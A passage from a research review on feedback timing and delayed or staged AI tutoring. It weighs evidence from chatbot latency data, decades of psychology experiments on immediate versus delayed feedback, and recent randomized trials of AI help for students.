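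People showed no detectable preference for answers that streamed more slowly. The estimated effect of doubling the wait on an answer's chance of winning ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' findings, because they delayed the first word and kept the writing speed fixed, while busy servers slow the whole answer.

Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. About 23% asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based only on busy servers was similar, though barely distinguishable from zero. But in the fastest 80% of conversations, with typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds, speed made almost no difference. In the slowest tenth, with a typical wait of 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask again than in the fastest tenth.

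The pattern was different in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a service that offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record conversations. Users there were also less likely to continue after a slow reply, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The typical reply on WildChat took only 6 seconds. This difference may be because people judge a wait against what they are used to, so someone who expects a reply in seconds would have less patience than someone who expects to wait half a minute.

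### What a wait might do in a tutor

The researchers in these studies recorded ratings, votes, choices and whether people continued. None of the studies measured learning, so any conclusion about students drawn from them is an inference.

Suppose Ana asks her tutor for help and waits 20 seconds for a solution. If she responds as Tan and colleagues' participants did, she may find the solution more thoughtful than if it had come quickly, without having done any more thinking herself. If the solution is wrong, her better opinion of it might make her less likely to check it, which would defeat the purpose of the delay. Efendić and colleagues' results on task difficulty suggest that this risk is greatest on hard problems, where a slow answer seems careful and a tutor may be more likely to make mistakes.

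The same wait could look like a fault on an easy equation. In Tan and colleagues' study, about one in seven of the people who commented on the delay suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection. Telling students that the wait is deliberate should remove that suspicion, and perhaps also the unearned credit that slow answers get. An attempt-first rule largely avoids both problems, because the tutor can reply promptly once Ana enters her 9.

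Some designers may want the extra trust. In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, from Maastricht University, Efendić suggests that managers adjust an algorithm's response time so that staff trust its predictions more, since algorithms tend to be more accurate than people. That reasoning suits a forecasting tool that is usually right. But a student also needs to learn to notice wrong answers, and timing that raises trust in every answer doesn't help with that.

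Discouraging further questions could do more harm with a tutor that gives hints than with one that gives solutions, because a student who leaves after the first hint may have nothing useful yet. On compar:IA, visitors who had already asked a second question were also less likely to ask another after a slow answer, although the estimate based on busy servers was too uncertain to confirm this. People who stop asking may have got what they needed, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng had no record of whether they had. But a 30-second wait before every hint adds two and a half minutes to a conversation of five hints, which gives students more reason to switch to a chatbot that doesn't make them wait.

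## When to give feedback: evidence from human learning

Research on the timing of feedback has measured learning, unlike the studies of slow answers. Psychologists have compared early and late feedback for more than sixty years, and the case for delay relies heavily on their finding that learners sometimes remember a late correction better than a quick one. Nearly all of these learners had already answered the question before they got feedback, so the studies are only indirect evidence about students who ask a chatbot for the solution before trying the problem themselves.

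### An old rule and its exceptions

Behaviourist psychologists, who trained animals with rewards, thought feedback should come at once. In 1954 B. F. Skinner was surprised that homework returned a day later had any effect at all. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences to receive feedback* (Mullet, Butler and colleagues, 2014) traces the rule of immediate feedback to laboratory work in which a reward was much less effective if it came even a few seconds late. But a correction also gives a person information, which they can use later.

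In the early 1960s Yvonne Brackbill and others tested the rule on elementary school children, who had to learn which of two pictures was correct. According to Smith and Kimball (2010), the children learned better when the answer came after a few seconds. Other researchers repeated the result with harder material, and psychologists now call it the delay-retention effect. A flaw in the original experiments was that the pictures stayed in view during the wait, so the children who waited also had more time to study them.

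In 1988 Kulik and Kulik combined the results of 53 studies in a meta-analysis. Immediate feedback usually worked better in studies with real classroom quizzes, while delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments where people learned the answers to a set of test questions. Experiments with lists, such as pairs of words, had mixed results. Kulik and Kulik gave more weight to the classroom studies and advised teachers to return quizzes as quickly as they could.

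Mullet and colleagues reviewed the classroom studies and found many of them faulty. In one, the immediate group saw the feedback twice and the delayed group only once. Others measured how fast people learned the right answers but not how long they remembered them. Mullet and colleagues knew of only one sound classroom study in which immediate feedback led to better results on a later test. In that 1968 experiment, students who got feedback right after each of eight unit tests did better on new questions in the final exam than students who got it three days later.

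Students in classroom studies may also have given immediate feedback more attention than delayed feedback. A teacher who gives feedback at once often goes through the test with the whole class, while one who gives it a week later may hand back marked papers that students put straight into their bags. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, mention the same explanation for why laboratory and classroom results differ, that busy students have moved on by the time late feedback arrives.

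### Why a late correction might stick

The explanation with the most evidence is spacing. People remember material better when they study it on separate occasions than when they spend the same total time on it in one sitting. In a common account that Fraundorf and colleagues describe, the later occasion reminds the learner of the earlier one, and being reminded strengthens the memory. Feedback can be a separate occasion from the attempt at a question, but only if some time passes between them. In an experiment that Mullet and colleagues describe, people read passages, took a test and saw the right answers either after each response or 24 hours later. On a test a week after that, they did better on the questions whose answers they had seen late.

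Spacing explains this most easily when the learner's first answer was right, because the learner then practises the same knowledge twice. It is less clear why spacing would help a learner replace a wrong answer.

Delayed feedback can also look better than it is because students see the answers closer to the test. If students take a quiz on Monday and a test the following Monday, those who get the quiz answers on Thursday have to remember them for four days, while those who get them at once have to remember them for seven. Janet Metcalfe and colleagues removed this advantage by fixing the time between the feedback and the test. According to *Timing Is Everything*, Pharmer's (2026) dissertation on feedback in computer-based training, schoolchildren still learned vocabulary better from delayed feedback, but college students learning harder words did equally well with immediate feedback.

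The evidence goes against a rival explanation, that delay helps by giving the learner time to forget a wrong answer, which then interferes less with the right one. If so, showing people their old mistakes along with the late correction should remove the benefit, but Mullet and colleagues report that it doesn't. Learners also tend to remember their mistakes quite well, and remembering one can make it easier to correct. Fraundorf and colleagues describe a related finding, the hypercorrection effect, in which people are especially likely to correct wrong answers they had been sure were right.

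Delayed feedback might also make learners judge their own work. Someone who hears "correct" or "incorrect" after every answer has little reason to check it themselves, and may struggle when the feedback stops. In the 1980s, psychologists who study physical skills made a similar argument, called the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that frequent feedback helps during practice but hurts on a test a day later. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* combined the experiments on feedback frequency and didn't find the predicted shift between an immediate test and a later one. Frequency is different from delay, but the result weakens the most developed version of the argument.

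Pharmer's data don't support it much either. In her first experiment, 81 adults read short passages on psychology, answered six questions on each set, and got feedback either after every question or after all six. They then predicted their scores on a coming test. After immediate feedback they predicted 96% and got 89%. After delayed feedback they predicted 85% and got 92%. On average, the delay replaced seven points of overconfidence with seven points of underconfidence. Overconfidence may do more harm, since it leads people to stop studying too early, but the delay didn't make people better at judging their own knowledge.

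### Three seconds

Of the mechanisms, only the remaining one, anticipation, could justify a wait of seconds. A series of experiments at Iowa State University tested it. In the first, 31 students studied 36 faces with first names. They then saw a face for 8 seconds and typed a name, and the correct name appeared for 2 seconds, either immediately or after a 3-second blank screen. After three rounds and a five-minute distraction, they took a final test. For faces they had got wrong in the first round, students recalled 75% of the names when the feedback had been delayed and 68% when it had been immediate.

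The delayed condition took three seconds longer, so a second experiment with 51 students added the same three seconds in other ways. Some names stayed on the screen for 5 seconds instead of 2, and some faces stayed up for 11 seconds before the student could answer. Of the names they had missed at first, students later recalled 69% after the blank-screen delay, 63% after a longer look at the answer, 60% after extra time to think before answering, and 58% with no extra time. The delay's advantage over a longer look at the answer was borderline, but it appeared again in the third experiment.

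That experiment tested what people do during the blank screen. For some of the faces, the 36 students spent the three seconds counting shapes. They recalled 82% of the names after an empty wait, 76% after a longer look at the answer and 69% after counting shapes. If the benefit came from forgetting the wrong guess, counting should have done no harm and might have helped. The students must have been doing something useful during the empty wait, such as making another guess or getting curious about the answer.

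Another Iowa State study offers some evidence that curiosity matters. Students guessed the answers to trivia questions, such as the colour of a grasshopper's blood, and rated how much they wanted to know each answer. Macmillan's *Wait for It* reports that a delay of several seconds improved memory only when people were curious. A student who wants to finish a worksheet may not be curious enough to benefit.

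These experiments are good evidence about a narrow case. The final test came minutes later, so they can't show that the benefit lasts. The material was names, which people either recall or don't. Three extra seconds helped after people answered but did almost nothing before they answered, which is when most proposals to slow down a chatbot would add the wait.

### Difficulty and failed attempts

Spacing is one of what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls desirable difficulties, conditions that make practice harder or less accurate but make the learning last longer. Pharmer explains the idea with two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it connects to everything else a person knows. Rereading a page raises retrieval strength for an hour or so, which feels like learning. Recalling the page with the book closed is harder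 but adds more storage strength.

Practice tests are the best-documented example. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who tested themselves outscored those who reread by 0.41 standard deviations when the final test came within a day, and by 0.69 when it came later. If the final test follows immediately, however, rereading leads to higher scores.

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can benefit from it. A practice test strengthens the answers people get right, but it helps with the ones they miss only if they get feedback. It is also unclear whether late feedback counts as a difficulty, since Pharmer's participants did not rate it as more demanding or more frustrating than immediate feedback.

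Productive failure, a term associated with Manu Kapur, applies the idea to whole lessons. Students try to solve a problem before being taught the method, and the teacher then explains the method using their attempts. For example, a class might invent ways to measure which of two athletes is more consistent before learning about standard deviation. Most of these measures fall short, and the hope is that students then see what the standard method is for. Productive failure depends on both the attempt and an explanation that uses it.

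Memory researchers have studied this on a much smaller scale. Tanaka, Miyatani and Iwaki (2019), in *Response Format, Not Semantic Activation, Influences the Failed Retrieval Effect*, describe experiments in which people saw a word such as "tide" and guessed which word went with it (in this case, "beach"). About 95% of guesses were wrong. People who guessed wrongly and then saw the pair remembered it better than people who had only read it. Several experimenters found that this benefit disappeared with word pairs if the right answer came later, but it survived a 24-hour delay with trivia questions.

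Another experiment that Tanaka and colleagues describe comes close to comparing an attempt-first rule with a timer. People saw trivia questions either together with the answers or 5 to 30 seconds before them. Having a chance to answer improved their scores on the final test, but how long they had made no difference, even though people with more time got more questions right initially. This result favours requiring an attempt over setting a timer. However, trivia is a special case because people can't work out facts such as who was on a magazine cover in 1938, while a student solving an equation may well need two minutes.

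### A week's delay in an engineering course

Mullet and colleagues tested the laboratory finding in an upper-level engineering course on signals and systems at the University of Texas at El Paso. Students did weekly homework online, working out each solution before they saw any multiple-choice options. One class could open the worked solutions as soon as the deadline passed, and the other had to wait another week. Everyone had to open them to get credit. On exams with new problems on the same concepts, the class that waited got 92% right and the other class 84%, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. The two classes had done equally well on the homework.

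The analysis included only 24 students, with one class per condition, so some other difference between the classes could have produced the gap. The second experiment was stronger, because all 36 students alternated between immediate and delayed solutions from week to week. The delay helped again. When students had to open the solutions, they got about 81% of exam questions right on topics with a week's delay and about 65% on topics with immediate solutions. The advantage was about as large on exams three or four weeks after the homework as on exams one or two weeks after, so having seen the delayed solutions more recently doesn't seem to explain it.

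The "immediate" feedback in Mullet and colleagues' study was much slower than a chatbot's. To prevent copying, they released solutions only after the deadline. In the first experiment, students opened them on average 4.1 days after doing the problems, compared with 11.6 days in the delayed class. The experiment therefore compared a shorter delay with a longer one, and both allowed some forgetting. Mullet and colleagues say it can't determine the value of feedback given right after each problem. They also had no record of whether students who faced the longer wait asked a friend.

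In the second experiment, 90% of the students who answered the survey strongly preferred immediate feedback, and none preferred to wait. Most also believed that immediate feedback had helped them "a lot more", although they had tried both kinds and done better with the delay.

Pharmer found the same preference, and her results show that it is a poor guide to what works. Before her first experiment, 94% of people chose immediate feedback, and 84% still did after trying both. Their scores on questions they had seen before were about the same with either, but on new questions about the same concepts they got 78% right after delayed feedback and 70% after immediate feedback. In a second experiment, she tested people again two days later on familiar questions, and the timing of the feedback made no difference.

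### Thirty-eight classes

The two Texas experiments were small, and the result of each only just reached statistical significance. Small studies with such borderline results tend to overstate effects. *ManyClasses 1* was a much larger test. Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021) describes how the Indiana University researchers Benjamin Motz and Emily Fyfe recruited teachers in 17 disciplines at five universities. The teachers gave 2,081 students in 38 courses feedback on their own assignments, some of it immediately and some a few days later, and the researchers compared the students' results on later class assessments.

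The estimated effect of timing was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out an average benefit close to the size that Mullet and colleagues found, from either immediate or delayed feedback. The researchers had also listed in advance 40 features of classes and students that might change the effect, and none reliably did. Motz told Indiana Public Media (2021) that there was "zero evidence" that getting grades and correctness feedback immediately benefits students. There was no general evidence that delaying feedback helped either.

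An average effect of zero could still mean that the delay helped some classes and hurt others. Pharmer notes that delayed feedback looked slightly better in courses with more quizzes and where students had to recall an answer instead of choosing one, which is where spacing should work best. Few of the 38 classes were like this, and the differences could be due to chance. Mullet's engineering students, who had to write out solutions, would fit the pattern.

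A 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between immediate and delayed feedback in lessons that use technology. Delayed feedback improved achievement by an average of 0.56 standard deviations and immediate feedback by 0.41, but the delayed figure was based on only 7 studies, compared with 38 for the immediate one. These figures are from Clearing House Unterricht's German summary for teachers, *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026).

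With only seven studies of delayed feedback, one could determine the result. If six had found an effect of 0.42 and the seventh an effect of 1.40, their average would be 0.56, and without the seventh there would be no advantage worth mentioning. The comparison is also indirect, because the two groups of studies may have differed in subject, students' age or what the feedback contained. In the same meta-analysis, feedback that only marked an answer right or wrong had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for giving the correct answer and 0.69 for explaining it, and those differences were significant. If the seven delayed studies used more explanations, that alone could account for the gap.

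Some recent comparisons have also found little difference between short delays and none. Larsen, Elliott and colleagues, in *Timing's not everything*, gave 41 medical students feedback either after each question or after each block of questions, and the two worked equally well. Jones, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Timing*, gave 332 undergraduates a statistics quiz, and students who got feedback after every fifth question scored as well on it as those who got feedback after every question. A third group, which got only a total score at the end, reported more anxiety about statistics, though this could be because they never saw any corrections.

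### When waiting hurts

Late feedback can make some skills harder to learn. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), students sorted 600 rectangles of dots into two categories by trial and error. For some students the category depended only on the rectangle's size, and for others on a combination of size and density that is hard to put into words. Students heard a tone after every answer or a batch of tones after every six. Over the last 100 rectangles, the delay made almost no difference to accuracy on the size rule (85% with immediate tones and 84% with late ones), but it lowered accuracy on the combined rule from 82% to 71%. These averages exclude students who never learned the categories, including 8 of the 24 who had the combined rule and late tones, so the true effect was probably larger.

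One explanation is that people learn such categories by habit, through a burst of the brain chemical dopamine after success. The burst would have to arrive while the brain still holds a trace of what the person saw and did. Höltje (2020) describes brain imaging consistent with this, in which late feedback draws on the hippocampus, a region that supports memory for facts and events. But other experimenters found that late feedback can also hurt people learning a two-part rule they could easily state, which suggests that the burden on memory may be the cause. The batch of tones also carried less information, because all the tones for correct answers came before all the tones for wrong ones. A student who heard four high tones and two low ones could not tell which two rectangles they had got wrong.

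Language teachers also have to decide when to correct mistakes in conversation. A learner who says "he go yesterday" and immediately hears "he went" can compare the two while still remembering what they meant to say. According to one theory, this is possible for about 40 seconds. Xu and Zeng (2023), in *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning*, reviewed 20 experiments that compared immediate and delayed correction. Nine favoured immediate correction on at least one measure, eight found no difference and three favoured delay. Immediate correction did best in typed chat, while timing made no difference in computer exercises, which most resemble quizzes. This tally gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, and one study had only two participants. Still, it gives no reason to delay corrections in a language lesson.

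Delay also does harm if learners repeat a mistake while they wait. If Ana solves ten equations with brackets and gets no feedback until the end, she may forget to multiply the second number in every one. Mullet and colleagues suspect that immediate feedback is better for this kind of concentrated practice.

Students don't always read feedback. When Mullet and colleagues made opening the solutions optional, students opened them for only 47% of problems, compared with 94% when it was required, and their exam scores were lower. The benefit of delaying feedback also shrank, from 0.57 to 0.23 standard deviations. The delay had little effect on how many solutions students opened, but they went back to delayed solutions less often, and a third of the students in the optional group said they never looked at the delayed feedback, while none said this about the immediate feedback. A teacher who delays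 feedback has to make sure that students still read it.

### How long each mechanism needs

The mechanisms need waits of very different lengths, and they differ in what the learner has to do before and during the wait.

| Mechanism | Waits in the experiments | What the learner must do | Does it support a 30-second lock before a chatbot answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | A day to a week | Return to the problem after some forgetting | No, the wait is far too short |
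| Fading of the wrong answer | A day or more | Forget the error | No, and the evidence for it is weak |
| Self-assessment | Until the end of a set of questions, or longer | Judge an answer before hearing the verdict | Only if the learner already has an answer |
| Anticipation | 3 seconds | Answer, then keep thinking about it | Only after an answer, and 30 seconds is untested |
| Failed attempt | 5 to 30 seconds, with no gain from longer ones | Try to answer | Only if the learner uses the time to try |

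Mullet's result is the one most likely to be cited in an argument for slowing down a chatbot, but it is about spacing out study. A student who waits 30 seconds for a solution does not forget the equation in that time and is still in the same study session, so the research on week-long delays gives no reason to expect a benefit from such a short wait.

Spacing doesn't require a tutor to withhold feedback either. Mullet's students met each concept once in the homework and again in the late solutions. Ana could enter her 9, learn at once that she forgot to multiply the 4, and get another equation with a bracket a week later. That would space her practice without leaving her to believe for a week that 9 was right.

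## Experiments that delayed or staged AI help for students

The last two premises of the argument for delay are that holding back an AI tutor's help gets students to think more and that the extra thinking is worth the time. Since 2023, several teams have tested these premises by randomly assigning students to different versions of the same AI help. Some versions made students wait, while others required an attempt, gave hints before the answer, or made students write about their mistakes.

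### Reading before the tutor opens

Fischer and colleagues ran the most direct test of a timed delay, in a Berlin laboratory in February 2025. Their 334 university students first read an extract from an economics textbook and took a 25-question baseline test on it. They then had 25 minutes to study a second, seven-page extract. A control group had only the text. A second group could also question a GPT-4 tutor, which drew its answers from the textbook, throughout the session. A third group had only the text for the first 10 minutes, then got access to the tutor as well. All three groups took a second test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

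The researchers had predicted that the delayed group would do best, because students who read first should ask better questions. But the students with open access did best, scoring 0.34 sd above the control group. The delayed group scored only 0.13 sd above it, which could be chance. The 0.21 sd gap between the two AI groups was borderline (p = 0.066), meaning a gap this large would appear about one time in fifteen if timing made no difference. The p-value implies a plausible range of about zero to 0.42 sd in favour of open access. This is weak evidence that the delay did harm, but it makes a benefit very unlikely in this setting.

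Students with open access still read the book for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking their first question. The delayed group read for 11.2 minutes, so they typically asked about a minute after the tutor opened. They asked many questions at first and then fewer, whereas the open group asked more as the session went on. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the delayed students had been storing up confusions that the others cleared up as they read. They also stress that the delayed students asked more questions per minute of access, but this is mostly because the two groups asked about the same number (7.0 and 6.1) and the delayed group had only 15 minutes of access instead of 25.

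The paper's title says the tutor did not crowd out reading effort, but that is more than the study showed, because the researchers timed reading only up to the first question. A student who chatted for the remaining 19 minutes would have the same recorded reading time as one who kept returning to the text.

The delay may have changed what students asked. Those with open access asked for summaries and memory aids somewhat more often, and for explanations of concepts somewhat less often, although both differences were borderline. The delayed group didn't score higher, even though supporters of delay would prefer the questions it asked. Its students enjoyed preparing for the test more than the control group did, and their confidence in their scores rose as much as the open group's. When the researchers asked how long a student should read before turning to an AI tutor, the AI groups said about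 15.5 minutes and the control group said 17. Both waits are longer than the one in the experiment, which had not raised the delayed group's scores.

The delay also removed 10 of the 25 minutes of tutoring, so the experiment can't separate the effect of late help from that of less help. A cleaner design would include a group that had the tutor only at the beginning, as Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) did for a critical-thinking task, alongside groups with access throughout, only late or never. Fischer and colleagues' students were reading, so the tutor had no finished answer for them to copy. Delaying access to a chatbot that solves equations might help more. The students took the test immediately after studying. The Middlebury students' gains from open access to ChatGPT lasted a week, but Contractor and Reyes didn't compare open access with delayed access.

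In a proof-writing course, Chen and colleagues gave some students AI help weeks before others, in effect a much longer timed delay. The students who waited did about as well on the next midterm, but 16 of the 75 with early access never used the help, which would have shrunk any difference.

Kubilay and Mumcu (2026), in *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, registered a larger trial, planned for about 2,500 students aged 16 to 18 in five groups. Four groups can request an AI's solution to a problem. These groups differ in whether students can request it from the start or only after a fixed point, and in whether the solution is correct or wrong. The fifth group works alone. Everyone then solves a second problem without help. The design can test whether waiting helps students catch a wrong solution and whether it improves their next unaided attempt. With 500 students per group, it should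 detect differences of about nine percentage points. The researchers also planned to record whether students had entered an answer before seeing the AI's, to check whether anyone used the wait to think. The trial's registered end date was 26 June 2026, and no results have appeared yet.

### Trying the problem first

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 people practice math problems. Some tried each problem before seeing its correct answer, and others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, while others also got an explanation from a language model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, people who got explanations did better on later test questions than those who saw only answers, and the gains were greatest for people who had tried the problems first.

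The experiment by Kumar and colleagues is good evidence for requiring students to attempt a problem before getting AI help, because people got the same help in either order. The result also fits the research on productive failure. But the researchers set the order for each person, whereas a student at home can get around such a rule by making a token attempt.

Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested delayed AI help in an online graduate class in data manipulation at the University of Michigan. For two assignments, 97 students compared a correct program with a similar faulty one and wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author without giving away the solution. One group worked alone. Another could click a button at any time to see a hint by GPT-4. The third group wrote their own hints, then saw GPT-4's and revised their own. The students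 knew that GPT-4's hints could be wrong, and many were poor.

The researchers rated the final hints on a seven-point scale. Students who wrote first scored about 1.1 points higher than students without AI, and students with the button scored about 0.75 higher. In the group without AI, 45% of the hints missed every mistake in the program, compared with 25% in the group with the button and 12.5% in the group that wrote first. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the improvement from writing first was statistically significant. The difference between the two AI groups, the most relevant comparison for a delay, was not significant.

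After seeing GPT-4's hint, about 52% of the students who had written their own first improved it in revision, but 39% made at least one change for the worse. One student's hint originally asked whether the reader was using the right column, and the revised hint named the column. Students in both AI groups tended to miss the mistakes that GPT-4 had missed, even an easy one such as rounding to five decimal places against the instructions. Writing first apparently didn't stop students from treating GPT-4's list of mistakes as complete.

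Writing first took more time, but the difference shrank. In the first week, the median student who wrote first spent 28 minutes on the activity, compared with 11 or 12 minutes in the other groups. By the second week, the medians were 13 and 10 minutes, respectively. The students who wrote first may have become quicker or put in less effort.

On a debugging test at the end of the course, students who had worked alone averaged 5.70 out of 10, those who had written first 5.67 and those with the button 4.75. A gap of almost a point, or about half a standard deviation, would matter if real, but the differences could be due to chance. The analysis included only 55 students, 15 of them from the group that wrote first, partly because a misprint in the syllabus made the test look optional. Even if the differences are real, writing first seems to have prevented a loss from using the AI but not to have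 improved on working without it. Most students in all three groups liked the activity, and those who worked alone were the most willing to do it again.

### Hints before the answer

A tutor can also hold back part of its help after an attempt. If Ana enters 9, the tutor might praise her for moving the terms correctly and suggest she check the bracket again. It would show her the answer and explain it only if she got the problem wrong again.

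In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Jie Cao and others tested this arrangement on 199 American college students recruited through a website for paid studies. Through 13 tasks, the students learned a principle of instructional design, that people learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone. GPT-5 commented on each answer. One group first got an encouraging comment and a hint, and saw the correct answer with an explanation only after failing a second time. The other group saw the answer and an explanation every time.

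Students who got hints first scored lower on the test that followed, 10.4 out of 20 against 11.2 after adjusting for their earlier scores, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.02). They had spent about the same time on the tasks, 31 minutes compared with 29. Although they learned less, they found the feedback more encouraging, felt more independent and reported more mental effort, as supporters of the design had hoped.

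Cao and colleagues looked for the reason with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as how encouraged students felt. The analysis estimates how much the design changed that step, then how large a difference in test points was associated with each one-unit difference in the step among students with the same design and earlier score. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that passed through the step.

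| Intermediate step | Change due to hints first | Test points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling encouraged (1–5 scale) | +0.45 | +0.50 | +0.22 |
| Feeling independent (1–5 scale) | +0.35 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Mental effort (1–9 scale) | +0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Number of tasks with three or more submissions | +0.57 | −0.33 | −0.19 |

The products add up to about +0.07 points, while the total effect was −0.83, so the four steps explain none of the loss and −0.90 points remain unexplained. Cao and colleagues still emphasize the repeated submissions. They suggest that students clicked through the hints to reach the answer, a habit that researchers have seen in older tutoring software and call "gaming the system." They propose a mandatory pause before a second attempt.

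That interpretation needs caution because only the first column comes from random assignment. Students who needed three tries may have found the material harder, which would lower their scores with or without gaming. Students also rated the feedback after the test, so those who felt they had done well may have remembered the feedback as more encouraging.

A simpler explanation is that students who got hints first saw fewer explanations. Those who answered correctly on the first try got only praise and advice, while the comparison group also got an explanation of why the answer was right. In Cao and colleagues' data, the hints-first students averaged 21.3 submissions on the 13 tasks and made three or more on an average of 2.1 tasks. If everyone answered every task, the average student resubmitted on at most about six tasks and never saw a full explanation on the rest. Holding back the answer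 might do less harm if the tutor always gave the explanation in the end.

### Writing about mistakes

A tutor might instead give all its feedback at once and require students to think about it before they move on. *Benefit or Bottleneck?*, by a Carnegie Mellon team that included Michael Asher and Paulo Carvalho, tested this with people learning Python. Everyone wrote short pieces of code and got personalised AI feedback. Half also had to type an explanation of what had gone wrong and why, with their own code and the corrected version side by side. Participants had eight minutes for the whole activity, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows*.

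Explaining their mistakes doubled the time that people spent on feedback and cut the number of problems they practised by 40%. People who did not explain their mistakes did better at the end of the session. They also did slightly better on a test of applying what they had learned to new problems, but that gap could be chance. The researchers had expected beginners to benefit most from explaining their mistakes but found no sign of it. Both versions clearly beat a good instructional video, by 0.66 to 0.93 standard deviations.

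Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, asked students questions when they requested AI hints on programming assignments in another online Michigan course. In the first of two trials, some students got a question before they saw the hint, some got it afterwards and some got no question. Answering was optional, and students wrote something far more often when the question came first. Of the 18 comments that students wrote after seeing a hint, 11 were about the hint itself, such as a complaint that it wasn't relevant. A question before the help is therefore more likely to get students to write about their own problem.

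Writing more didn't make students better at the assignments, as they solved the problem on their next submission about as often in every group (23% with the question first, 22% with no question and 19% with the question afterwards). This is a crude measure of learning, and with 34 students the trial could have detected only very large differences. The researchers also didn't compare how long students spent.

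In the second trial, the system showed every student a question before each hint, and students could again leave the box blank. Some students were asked only what the bug might be, while the others were also asked how it affected the program and how to fix it. The longer question led more students to suggest a fix, but they rated the hints as helpful less often. Choi and colleagues conclude that good reflection and satisfaction conflict. The evidence for this is weak because their test counted 381 ratings from at most 64 students as if each came from a different person. The system also passed students' answers to the AI, so the two groups may have received different hints.

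Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, had 25 graduate students training as therapists practise talking to AI patients for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four ways to review it, with or without AI feedback and with questions about either the whole conversation or particular replies. Students rated AI feedback combined with questions about particular replies 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.6 for questions about the whole conversation without feedback.

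Few students did the reflection, however. They completed 16 of 88 reviews of particular replies and 1 of 48 reviews of whole sessions, so most of the ratings probably came from students who had written little or nothing. A software bug also kept some students from seeing the questions about whole sessions. The only result close to a measure of learning was that students asked fewer strong questions in the session after the review they had rated highest. Software scored the questions, and the researchers suggest that students may have been trying techniques it didn't recognise.

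### A case where reflection lasted

The most favourable evidence comes from Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*. In compulsory first-year science courses at four universities, 1,176 students in 48 classes wrote three short scientific arguments over several weeks and revised each one after feedback. Ates assigned each class to one of four kinds of feedback. The first group got comments from two classmates, and the second got comments from GPT-5 as soon as they submitted a draft. The third group judged their own drafts against the marking criteria before seeing GPT-5's comments. The fourth group did the same as the third, but also got classmates' comments and wrote a short memo on which suggestions they had accepted or rejected. GPT-5 could point out weaknesses and suggest changes but not rewrite the text.

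In week 10, at least a week after the last revision, all students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, with no AI or internet. Students who had received GPT-5's comments immediately averaged 11.5 out of 16, while those who had judged their own work first averaged 12.6, 0.39 standard deviations higher. The group with every kind of feedback averaged 12.9, and students who had only classmates' comments averaged 11.8. Immediate AI comments had improved revised drafts more than classmates' comments did, but students who received them did no better on the later test.

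Students who judged their own work first said in interviews that doing so helped them use the AI's comments for comparison instead of as an answer key. Some students who got the comments immediately found them fast and useful but too directive. In an exploratory analysis, the disadvantage of immediate AI comments was greater for students who had begun the course with less skill at using feedback. This is the opposite of the pattern that Buçinca and colleagues reported for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and it suggests that requiring students to judge their own work first may help those who wouldn't do it by themselves.

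Ates didn't equalise the time students spent, and he acknowledges that the designs differed in workload as well as order. The self-evaluation also gave students practice at applying the criteria that examiners later used to mark the new argument. On the test of scientific concepts, the advantage over immediate AI comments was smaller (0.17 sd) and could be due to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that this package produced better arguments later, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from putting the student's judgement before the AI's.

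### Why the results differ

The table compares the five experiments that imposed an extra step or a wait and then gave an unaided test.

| Experiment | What the researchers imposed | Time on task | Unaided test, compared with prompt AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 10 minutes of reading before the tutor | Same for all | 0.21 sd lower, borderline |
| Singh and colleagues | Own hint before the AI's | Longer, mostly in the first week | About 0.5 sd higher, could be chance |
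| Cao and colleagues | Hints before the answer | About the same | About 0.33 sd lower |
| *Benefit or Bottleneck?* | Written explanation of each mistake | Same for all | Lower at the end of the session |
| Ates | Self-evaluation before the AI's comments | Extra step, not equalised | 0.39 sd higher, at least a week later |

In the three experiments with lower scores, students lost something useful to the delay or the extra step. Fischer and colleagues' students lost tutoring time, Cao and colleagues' lost explanations, and the Python learners lost practice. In Ates's classes and in Singh and colleagues' course, students got the full AI help and did extra work. This pattern fits the direction of all five results, but it remains a hypothesis because there are so few experiments and the extra work also took extra time.

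The experiments also differed in how much instant help could replace students' thinking. In the Python experiment, Cao and colleagues' experiment and Ates's classes, it could hardly do so, because the students who got prompt feedback had already attempted each task. Students who can ask for help at any moment can skip that step. In a three-month study of chess clubs that Knowledge at Wharton describes, players who could call on an AI tutor whenever they liked improved by 30%, while players who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64%. Open access did better in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a student reading economics can use a tutor to understand the text, whereas a chess player who asks for the best move skips the exercise.

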